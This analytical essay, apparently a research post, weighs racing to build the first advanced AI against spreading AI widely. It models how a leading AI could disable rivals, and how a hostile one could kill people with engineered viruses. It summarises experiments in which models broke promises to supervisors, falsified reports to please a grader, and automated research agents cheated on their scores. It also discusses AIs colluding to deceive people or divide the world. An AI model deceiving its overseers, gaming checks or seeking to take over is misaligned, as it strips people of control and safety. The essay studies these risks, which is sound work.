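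Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate on a similar question was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. Selection bias could also make the AI Impacts survey's estimate too low. Companies at the frontier publish less than they used to, so the survey probably under-represents their staff, some of whom are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its subjects through its own contacts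 and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

Forecasters gave lower figures when the question was narrower. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within a five-year period. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives a median estimate of 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The second scenario is closer to a world with advanced AI. But the question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive, and it includes mass deaths from which humanity recovers.

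"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. A company could cause losses of that size without endangering anyone's control of the future, so these figures are almost no help in estimating p.

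The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. That definition is very close to the one behind p. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

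None of these people estimated p for a race. Most answered a question about all future AI, so their figures include disasters that a later system causes after a harmless first one, and disasters in which people misuse an obedient AI. This makes the figures too high as estimates of p. Doubting that anyone will build advanced AI pushes a respondent's figure too low, and so does expecting governments to impose strict safety rules before it arrives. Each respondent also has to average over every project that might win the race.

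People who build models sometimes take a risk figure from such surveys anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* justifies its 15 per cent risk by citing the 2023 survey, in which between 38 and 51.4 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcomes. Those percentages are shares of researchers, and they do not imply a risk of 15 per cent or any other particular figure.

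### What experiments reveal about aims

Two sets of experiments from 2026 address the first of the three probabilities more directly. Both concern reinforcement learning or other further training, in which developers adjust a model based on its scores.

Such training may teach a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, instead of doing what its developers want. The two usually produce the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents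 with the two preferences swapped. If the model tries to please its grader, the first copy should be more willing than the second to finish the task at any cost.

They applied this to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. In tests of coding style the trend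 was clear on some tasks and weak or mixed on others.

This is evidence against relying on good behaviour in tests, and so against the hope that failures will always be found early. A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when nobody is grading. But the 87 per cent rate of broken promises comes from one altered model in one coding exercise. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. Seeking high scores is also different from seeking to take over, and the experiment did not test whether a model could escape control or do irreversible harm.

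The other experiments give more reason for hope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do the work of safety researchers. The agents tried to make small open models less prone to ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking and flattery of the user. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. A separate test that the agents never saw checked whether the improvement was real.

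The agents' best method for each of the ten failures improved on the original model in the hidden test. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8. This raised the model's score in a safety audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

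If AI can do safety research this cheaply, p could fall quickly, especially for a project that has enough of a lead to use the results. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already know how to measure. The agents could not work on a failure without a test for it, and there may be no test for a failure that appears only in far more capable systems. The experiment also did not show whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Monitors caught these cases, but the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

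*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, describes a less visible way for the plan to fail. If the AI researchers find no solution, people will know and can hold back. But if the research contains errors that neither humans nor AIs notice, people will go ahead, believing the next system is safe. A low estimate of p from the leading project would then be a result of those errors. The experiments measure success only on problems that people can check, so they cannot show how common such errors would be on other problems.

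### The estimates against the thresholds

The thresholds of 40, 70 and 95 per cent apply to people who value diffusion at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 respectively. The table treats each estimate as if it were the p for racing, which is generous for the reasons above, and shows the strategy the rule would then favour.

| Whose estimate | Estimate | Threshold 40% | Threshold 70% | Threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
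| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Racing | Racing | Racing |
| Researchers surveyed in December 2024 (mean) | 18% | Racing | Racing | Racing |
| Bengio | 20% | Racing | Racing | Racing |
| Irving | About 50% | Diffusion | Racing | Racing |
| Three Chalmers mathematicians | 60–80% | Diffusion | Depends on the figure | Racing |
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Diffusion | Diffusion | Diffusion |

The people named do not recommend these strategies. LeCun, whom TVW quotes, thinks "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", a fear the rule leaves out.

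Most researchers' estimates fall well below all three thresholds, so on these figures the common claim seems to hold for anyone who values diffusion at 0.6 or less. But at the lowest threshold, the result is sensitive to which project wins the race. Suppose a supporter of racing puts the risk from her chosen project at the survey mean of 18 per cent, but thinks it has only an even chance of beating a rival with an 80 per cent risk. Her overall p is then 49 per cent, so with a D of 0.6 she should choose diffusion.

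At the other end, if p is 97 per cent, diffusion is the better choice only if D is above 0.03. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons may doubt that D is even that high, because hundreds of groups using the same methods would face the same problem of building an AI whose aims nobody can inspect. If she puts D at 0.01, p would have to be above 99 per cent for diffusion to be better. At 97 per cent she should still prefer racing, although both strategies would almost certainly end in disaster.

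## Whether the first AI can shut out all later ones

If the first advanced AI cannot dominate later ones, its character matters much less, because a friendly one could not protect people from a dangerous successor and a dangerous one would face rivals strong enough to resist it. The case for racing therefore depends on the first system gaining a decisive advantage. The strongest version of this premise, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine, is that whoever first automates AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one.

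Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as enough technology and other strengths for "complete world domination", and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows this to having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. A project whose AI was ten times as capable as any other would still lack this advantage if a rival government could retaliate with nuclear missiles. To get a decisive advantage, the first AI must improve so fast that rivals slightly behind it are soon far less capable than it is. It must also turn its extra ability into power before they catch up.

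### What a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how quickly AIs improve. Suppose that two projects follow the same path three months apart, and that an AI's ability doubles at regular intervals. If doubling takes six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it takes a month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it takes a week, about 8,000 times.

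These ratios stay constant as long as both projects keep doubling at the same rate. The leader pulls further ahead only if the doublings get faster, and the follower closes in if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Bostrom gives an example of doublings getting faster, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. In it, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover point", where it starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

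Training time, among other things, could keep the doublings slow. If training each new model takes three months, a project with a three-month lead is only one generation ahead, however fast its AI runs. Changes to the software around a model need no retraining and could come much faster, but nobody knows how much they can improve performance.

Experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a superintelligent agent with an ordinary one in a simulated search for useful ideas. When good ideas were easy to find, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast. When 75 per cent of the possibilities were useless, it was 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the ordinary agent took much longer, while the superintelligent agent's own search went from 12 steps to 13. If each step were a month-long laboratory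 experiment, those 13 steps would still take 13 months. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that most AI research happens on computers, where a step may take minutes. The objection is therefore weaker against rapid self-improvement than against the rapid invention of new weapons or medicines.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. This would be true if every project had to rely on its own AI and improvements did not become harder to find. But a rival could steal the leader's AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that current security cannot stop a state from stealing a model, and that a country afraid of being left behind might also use sabotage or missile strikes.

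But theft may not be enough to keep up with a very fast leader. A commenter on the LessWrong version of a Forethought essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that spying and leaks would continue at human speed even if the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal. A model stolen a month ago would then be more than eight years behind, measured at today's pace of progress. The thief would have to use the model immediately to speed up its own research, which would take a lot of computing power.

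### Turning ability into power

The quickest way for a leading AI to stop its rivals would probably be to attack their computers. It could shut down the machines that train competing systems, delete those systems' weights, or introduce small errors that ruin the training results. This might take only days, but it would have to work against every serious rival, including any with copies stored offline.

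Military dominance is harder. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a single step in ability may not be enough, and that a leader might have to get far enough ahead to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrents. *The free world must prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues more confidently that a lead in AI would achieve this. It predicts impenetrable missile defences and robot factories producing billions of drones, and says that this wouldn't require godlike advances. It also predicts economic growth of tens of per cent a year, which would leave other economies far behind within a decade.

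A decade is a long time to hold a lead. Suppose a country starts with 30 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. After ten years it has about 81 per cent, and it needs more than 23 years to reach 99 per cent. It would reach that share only if the others failed to copy its methods throughout that time.

The wait could be much shorter if growth kept accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading country could then eventually produce more than 99 per cent of global output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to. The analysis sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. Copying the leader's AI might not be enough to prevent this outcome. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that a country can match the leader's models but still lack its data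 centres or its widespread use of AI.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the struggle between a first AI and a second to a comparison of times. They assume that the first AI wants to remove anyone who could interfere with its plans, so it prepares an attack as soon as it can. The second expects this and prepares a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence. The model uses four periods:

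- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting independently and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Attack time is how long it then takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it takes to plan and set up a defence.
- Lag is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack can come after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag plus its takeoff time plus its defence time. The first AI becomes a single winner if

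takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

attack time < lag + defence time.

This is surprising, because people often argue as though the speed of takeoff would settle whether one AI will dominate. Suppose the lag is 30 days, the attack takes 20 and the defence takes 5. If takeoff lasts one day, the attack comes on day 21 and the defence would have been ready on day 36, so the first AI wins by 15 days. If takeoff lasts a year, those dates become day 385 and day 400, and the first AI still wins by 15 days.

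Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. If the second AI has fewer chips and takes longer to develop, the extra time has the same effect as a longer lag. The model also assumes that the success of an attack depends only on whether the defence is ready. If it depends on how much more capable the attacker is, the speed of takeoff matters again, since a fast-improving AI gets much further ahead in 30 days than a slow one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this, and leave open which assumption describes AI conflict better. If success does depend on the capability gap, Bostrom's example would be a good reason to expect a single winner.

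Nobody knows the other three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. They assume that each time follows a bell curve with a given average and standard deviation, which measures how widely the time is likely to vary. The table gives their two examples, with standard deviations in brackets. The times can be in days or any other unit, as long as it is the same throughout.

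| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | About 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3% |

In the first example, the attack is over long before the second AI has finished its takeoff. In the second, the attack takes 30 days on average, but the defence is ready after 18. These inputs are only illustrative, and changing them can change the answer sharply. If the lag in the second example doubles to 30 days, the chance of a single winner rises from 0.3 per cent to about 75 per cent.

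Someone who cannot estimate averages can instead judge which of the three times is likely to be longest. The first AI is sure to win if either the lag or the defence is longer than its attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects a lag of months, an attack lasting days and a defence that takes half as long as the attack. She thinks there is a 92 per cent chance that the lag or the defence will be longer than the attack. In the other 8 per cent of cases, the attack takes longest, but the first AI still wins if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack. Her probability that the first AI wins is therefore at least 92 per cent.

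Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein circulated a draft of the model for comment but seem never to have published it. The Center for AI Safety's profile page, *Simon Goldstein*, lists the draft without a journal, though it names one for another of his papers, and no later published version has been found.

### Whether attacks are faster, and whether the leader would attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to take less time than defences, based on an argument from computer security. If an attacker and a defender can each find one flaw in the defender's system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The balance may shift as both sides invest more, because a defender who can find nearly every flaw leaves the attacker with nothing to use. Advanced AIs might search that thoroughly, so the attacker's current advantage may not last.

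*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic about defence. Operators of critical infrastructure can leave known flaws unrepaired for years, and developing a cure for an engineered disease takes longer than creating the disease. It considers frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient. But even this software can be attacked before users receive a fix. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker can therefore be ready before a defender who already has the fix has delivered it. Permanently disabling a rival AI is a much bigger task, however,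 and a rival with good backups might recover from many successful attacks.

A leading AI that could win might still choose not to fight. In an extended version of the model, each AI weighs the value of victory against the harm from failure, such as retaliation or lost trade. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack unless failure would do it substantial harm. They expect it to be more cautious if it does not know whether it is first, since another AI may already be preparing to attack it.

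Additional rivals also make victory less likely, because the leader has to defeat them all. If it had a 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be about 35 per cent. The rivals could reduce that chance further by joining forces. But if they all ran the same software, the leader might be able to defeat them all by exploiting a single flaw.

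These considerations are a problem for people who want a careful project to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an AI without internet access would need longer to attack. A careful developer might keep its AI offline for this reason, in case the AI's aims were bad. If its aims turned out to be good, being offline would also slow its efforts to stop a dangerous rival. Supporters of racing hope that a friendly AI would protect everybody, but it can do so in the way they hope only if somebody gives it the means to disable other people's systems.

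### How far ahead the leaders are now

The lag is the easiest of the model's times to compare with present evidence. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps its weights private) had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that, so any such figure depends partly on when it is measured.

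The gap is larger in computer security, the ability most relevant to a quick attack. Barry's October 2026 comparison for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 and the best closed models scored 171, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

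The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones, but whether a single project can win depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which may also be closed. That lead is smaller: Mantell and Stewart give the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI 169 points each on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best 166. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on this index, or about four months. At the same rate, 3 points would be about six weeks. However, Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so the leaders' actual positions could be quite different.

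The measurements show that no developer has yet used a lead to shut the others out, and that followers have matched a leader's past performance within months. They do not show that followers could still do this once AI is driving its own development. Some of the catching up may depend on leaders selling access to their best AI. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that the company may have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A leader that stopped selling access would deprive its followers of those outputs.

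A short lead may also become more valuable as progress speeds up. *On Kimi K3* estimates that the model is at least four months behind and probably about six, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but adds that "the months are denser now". Suppose AI made the leader's research ten times as fast. A 93-day lead would then be worth 930 days of progress at today's rate, or about two and a half years. If the follower's research also became ten times as fast, it could make 93 days' worth of today's progress in about nine days. Today's gap could therefore widen or close quickly, depending on how soon the second project can automate its research after the first.

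### How the premise affects the choice

Let u be the probability that racing produces a single winner. With probability 1 − u, it produces a many-AI world, worth M. Racing is then worth

u(1 − p) + (1 − u)M.

Suppose first that diffusion is sure to produce an equally good many-AI world, so that it is worth M. Subtracting M from the value of racing leaves an advantage for racing of

u(1 − p − M).

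The sign of this expression does not depend on u, as long as u is above zero. With M at 0.4 and p at 20 per cent, racing is better by 0.4 if a single winner is certain and by 0.04 if the chance of a single winner is 10 per cent. With p at 80 per cent, racing is worse by 0.2 or 0.02 respectively. The threshold for p is 60 per cent for any u above zero. People who disagree about whether the first AI will shut out all later ones therefore disagree about how much the choice matters, but this alone gives them no reason to choose different strategies.

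A low u is not reassuring by itself, because M may be low too. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans. Many competing AIs could leave people similarly powerless.

The comparison changes if diffusion can fail to produce a many-AI world. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody dominates anyway, and that this winner, probably a quick and careless recipient, has a 95 per cent risk of being catastrophic. With M still at 0.4, diffusion is worth

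0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12.

If racing is sure to produce a single winner and p is 80 per cent, racing is worth 0.2 and is the better choice. The same person would choose diffusion if she expected it to work. The table shows how the threshold rises as diffusion becomes less reliable, with the other figures unchanged.

| Chance that someone dominates despite diffusion | Value of diffusion (D) | Threshold | Better if p is 80% |
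|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 60% | Diffusion |
| 40% | 0.26 | 74% | Diffusion |
| 80% | 0.12 | 88% | Racing |
| 100% | 0.05 | 95% | Racing |

At a p of 80 per cent, diffusion is better only if it keeps the chance of domination below about 57 per cent.

Diffusion may make no difference to this chance. If a single winner is 80 per cent likely under either strategy, a many-AI world is also equally likely under both, and M drops out of the comparison. Racing is then better whenever the chosen project would be less dangerous than the likely winner under diffusion. If that winner's risk is 95 per cent, diffusion is better only if p is above 95 per cent. This is almost exactly the common claim, and it holds here however good a many-AI world would be.

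The Lag-Attack-Defense model helps identify when diffusion would make a difference. Diffusion mainly shortens the lag, since the recipients start closer to the leader. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, the second AI can protect itself if it is less than 10 days behind. If the defence takes 40 days, the first AI wins even with no lag, and diffusion cannot prevent it. Diffusion is also less effective if the recipients cannot run what they receive. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download the model cannot run it.

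A close race also shortens the lag. If the leading projects stay within weeks of one another and defences are quick, many AIs could exist even if nobody gives AI away. Someone who thought any single winner would probably be catastrophic might then support the second-place project, even with no hope of it winning.

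## How many of the AIs must be friendly

Supporting the second-place project makes sense only if people are safer with several AIs than with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, in which one AI in ten is friendly, suggests that they are, since a large population would almost certainly include some friendly AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were on its side, but they don't say how large that is. If it is large enough, people would be safer with one AI than with several.

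### Three rules for ten AIs

Suppose, for illustration, that diffusion is sure to produce ten equally powerful AIs. Each has the same probability p of being one that would cause a catastrophe if it ruled alone, and is otherwise friendly. The ten are independent, so learning that one is friendly reveals nothing about the others. A good outcome is worth as much as a friendly single winner and a bad one is worth nothing. The chance of a good outcome then depends on which of three rules holds:

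- All ten must be friendly, because a single bad AI could kill everyone. The chance is (1 − p)¹⁰.
- One friendly AI is enough, because it could protect people from all the others. The chance is 1 − p¹⁰.
- At least two must be friendly, perhaps because the others would overpower a lone protector. The chance is 1 − p¹⁰ − 10(1 − p)p⁹.

Economists call the first kind of case "weakest link", as when a flood wall fails at its lowest point however high the rest is. They call the second "best shot", as when a search for a vaccine succeeds if any one laboratory finds one. The table compares the three rules with a single AI.

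| What a good outcome requires | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten AIs friendly | 11% | 0.1% | About 0% | About 0% |
| At least two of ten friendly | About 100% | 99% | 26% | 1.6% |
| At least one of ten friendly | About 100% | 99.9% | 65% | 18% |
| A single AI, which must be friendly | 80% | 50% | 10% | 2% |

When p is 90 per cent, as in the thought experiment, ten AIs are much better than one if only one or two of them need to be friendly, but there is almost no chance of a good outcome if all ten must be.

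In the last column, where people need two friendly AIs, ten AIs offer a 1.6 per cent chance when p is 98 per cent, while a single AI offers 2 per cent. Ten AIs make 45 pairs, but each pair has only a 0.04 per cent chance of both being friendly, which is too low for the number of pairs to make up for. Under this rule, ten AIs are better than one when p is below about 97.5 per cent and worse when it is above. This reverses the common claim that near-certain catastrophe favours diffusion, because only someone almost certain of catastrophe should race. If people need five friendly AIs, ten are better than one only when p is below about 58 per cent.

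A larger population of AIs makes the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better. Suppose there are a thousand AIs and people need at least a fifth of them, or two hundred, to be friendly. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, about a hundred will be, and the chance of reaching two hundred is practically zero. A single AI with a 10 per cent chance of being friendly would be far better. If each has a 30 per cent chance, at least two hundred will almost certainly be friendly, and the large population is far better than a single AI.

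Nobody knows which rule holds, so a reasonable person might assign a probability to each. Say she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all ten AIs must be friendly, a 25 per cent chance that one is enough, and a 25 per cent chance that two are enough. If p is 20 per cent, ten AIs give her a 55 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 80 per cent from a single AI. If p is 90 per cent, ten AIs give her a 23 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent from a single AI. By her estimates, diffusion becomes better than racing once p rises above about 50 per cent.

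This gives the common claim a better foundation than it usually has. When p is low, the main worry about having ten AIs is that one bad one will ruin everything. When p is high, some of the ten will almost certainly be bad, and the main hope is that one good one can save the situation. So the claim is right that someone who is unsure of the rule should move from racing to spreading AI widely as p rises, although her threshold for switching is well below near-certainty.

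### AIs that fail together

This calculation assumes that the ten AIs are independent, which may be its least realistic part. Developers use similar methods and copy one another's successes, so all ten AIs are likely to be unfriendly if nobody knows how to make an advanced AI friendly, and may all be friendly if somebody finds a reliable method and shares it. A 10 per cent chance for each AI could then mean a 10 per cent chance that developers have a method that works for all of them. In that case, ten AIs would offer the same 10 per cent chance of success as one, however many of them had to be friendly.

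The truth could easily lie between these extremes. Suppose there is an even chance that the ten AIs share a single fate and an even chance that they are independent. If p is 90 per cent, this similarity lowers the chance of a good outcome from the 65 per cent it would be with full independence to 38 per cent if one friendly AI is enough, and from 26 to 18 per cent if people need two. But if all ten must be friendly, it raises the chance from almost nothing to 5 per cent.

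How people spread AI therefore matters a great deal, because releasing one model's weights to a thousand holders creates a thousand copies of the same AI, with the same aims and hidden faults. Holders can make their copies differ by retraining them, but the difference is harmful if they remove a friendly model's restraints. Ten developers who each build a system from scratch come closer to providing ten independent chances of a friendly AI. A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that AIs of unrelated design would be more useful for checking one another, because they would be less likely to collude in deceiving people.

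AIs can also differ because their builders do. Suppose one careful developer is sure to produce a friendly AI and nine careless ones are sure to fail. The average chance is still 10 per cent, but exactly one AI will be friendly, so people's safety depends entirely on whether one is enough. This example is probably too simple, but it shows why it may be hard to improve the odds by publishing better safety methods. The developers who most need those methods may be the least willing to slow down and use them.

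A supporter of diffusion can answer that one good project may change what the others do. It could show that ordinary training produces dangerous aims, which would alarm its competitors and their governments, or that a safe method is commercially practical. Every additional serious project is another chance of such a discovery. This is a reason to want more than one developer, but mainly before anyone has built an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

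### Attacks that one AI can carry out alone

Which rule holds depends largely on whether it is easier to attack people or to protect them. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* points out that a dangerous AI might not need to defeat its rivals first. It could kill everybody from one place by building a very large nuclear bomb designed to spread radioactive cobalt, or by releasing an engineered virus. If such attacks are feasible and no one can stop them, all the AIs must be friendly, and each additional AI adds to the risk. Even if p is only 5 per cent, the chance that all of them are friendly is 60 per cent for ten AIs and 0.6 per cent for a hundred.

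The balance between two AIs may be quite different from the balance between an AI and people. An AI can keep backups in several countries and restart after losing most of its machines, while people need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and cannot be restored from a copy. Two AIs might therefore be safe from each other even if neither could keep people alive against the other's wishes. The Lag-Attack-Defense model covers only fights among AIs, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between an AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war.

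The friendly AIs also have to succeed every time. Suppose nine bad AIs each attempt one such attack a year, and the friendly AIs stop 99 per cent of attempts. People then have about a 91 per cent chance of surviving the first year but only a 40 per cent chance of surviving ten. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade, the friendly AIs would have to stop almost 99.9 per cent of attempts.

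These figures assume that bad AIs would keep trying and that defences would never improve, but both assumptions may be wrong. A friendly AI could improve defences over time by stockpiling vaccines, fitting air filters and watching the laboratories that make dangerous materials. An unfriendly AI would have good reason to wait while it still depended on people to run power stations and make chips. A world with many AIs is therefore probably safest early on, and supporters of diffusion need to explain what happens once AIs can manage without people.

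Making the AIs obedient would not remove the problem. If a thousand people each have an obedient AI, any one of them who wants to kill everyone is as dangerous as an AI with that aim. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that this danger is bad enough for the first people with a superhuman AI to declare a moratorium on further development and spread, and enforce it with their own AI. That would turn a world with many AIs back into one with a single dominant power.

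### Policing by other AIs

People might survive with few friendly AIs, or none, if the AIs restrained one another for their own reasons. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a network of such AIs to the immune system, which usually stops any of the body's roughly 30 trillion cells from multiplying without limit. The AIs could watch for any member that was growing too fast and stop it together, because their combined intelligence would exceed the rogue's.

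Turchin and Denkenberger think openness would make monitoring easier, because if developers normally shared their results, a sudden silence would be a warning. In 1939, German scientists stopped publishing on uranium, which hinted that they were working on a bomb.

The network would need many superhuman AIs, each of which gains from cooperating and has a peaceful way to settle disputes. The AIs would also need different final goals, so that a mistake in specifying one AI's goal would not ruin everything. The published version of the paper, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), adds that these goals must not destructively interfere with one another. Turchin and Denkenberger leave open whether such a network would be stable or collapse into war or a dictatorship by one AI.

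The comparison with the immune system also has a weak point. The body's cells share an interest in its survival because they die if it does. AIs with no concern for people would share an interest in stopping a rival from seizing all the computers, but they might have none in stopping it from releasing a virus that affected only humans. A group of AIs would protect people reliably only if some of them were friendly and could persuade or pay the rest to help, or if all of them needed people for something.

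Even so, policing can make it easier for a few friendly AIs to protect people. Without it, one friendly AI among ten might have to hold off nine enemies. If one of the nine tried to dominate and the other eight helped to stop it, the friendly AI could concentrate on threats to people that the others ignored. Mutual policing could thus reduce the number of friendly AIs that people need from several to one.

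### Bargains, coalitions and war

People might also benefit if AIs that wanted different things formed coalitions. The comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* considers two superintelligences in conflict, neither of which people could defeat on their own. If the two were closely matched, human help might decide which one won, so each would have a reason to offer people good terms. This could work even if neither AI were friendly, as long as the winner had needed human help and was willing to keep its promises afterward. The second condition is much harder to secure.

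Fighting wastes resources, so two rational AIs would normally do better to agree to a split that matches what each would have won. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that they would reach such an agreement, and cite two conditions under which the political scientist James Fearon argued that war can be rational. One is that the parties have private information, such as how strong they are, and a reason to lie about it. The other is that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. For example, a stronger AI might demand chips from a weaker one in return for peace, then use the chips to attack it. The weaker AI would foresee this and refuse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the stronger AI might keep its word if it had a great deal to gain from trade.

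A growing number of rivals could make war more likely. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of taking over the world if it attacks today. If it waits a year, it will have a 6 per cent chance of defeating its present opponents, but it expects five equally strong newcomers by then. If it has only a one in six chance of defeating all the newcomers too, its overall chance is 1 per cent. It therefore has a better chance if it attacks now, even though it will almost certainly fail. Repeated failed attacks would give people warnings that a patient AI would not. But they could also kill many people, and if a single attack could kill everyone, the warnings might come too late.

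AIs that were good at making binding agreements could avoid these wars. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes open-source programs that read one another's code to verify how each will respond to a request, which could let them cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. But AIs that trusted one another this much could also agree to divide the world among themselves. For humans, the result would be close to having a single winner whose aims were a compromise among those of the AIs in the agreement. People would be included only if they had something to offer or if a friendly AI insisted on it.

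Having many AIs does not by itself prevent this sort of cooperation. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents came from one developer and were working on the same test, so they had more reason to cooperate than rival AIs would. But giving many people access to one developer's model would produce the same kind of population.

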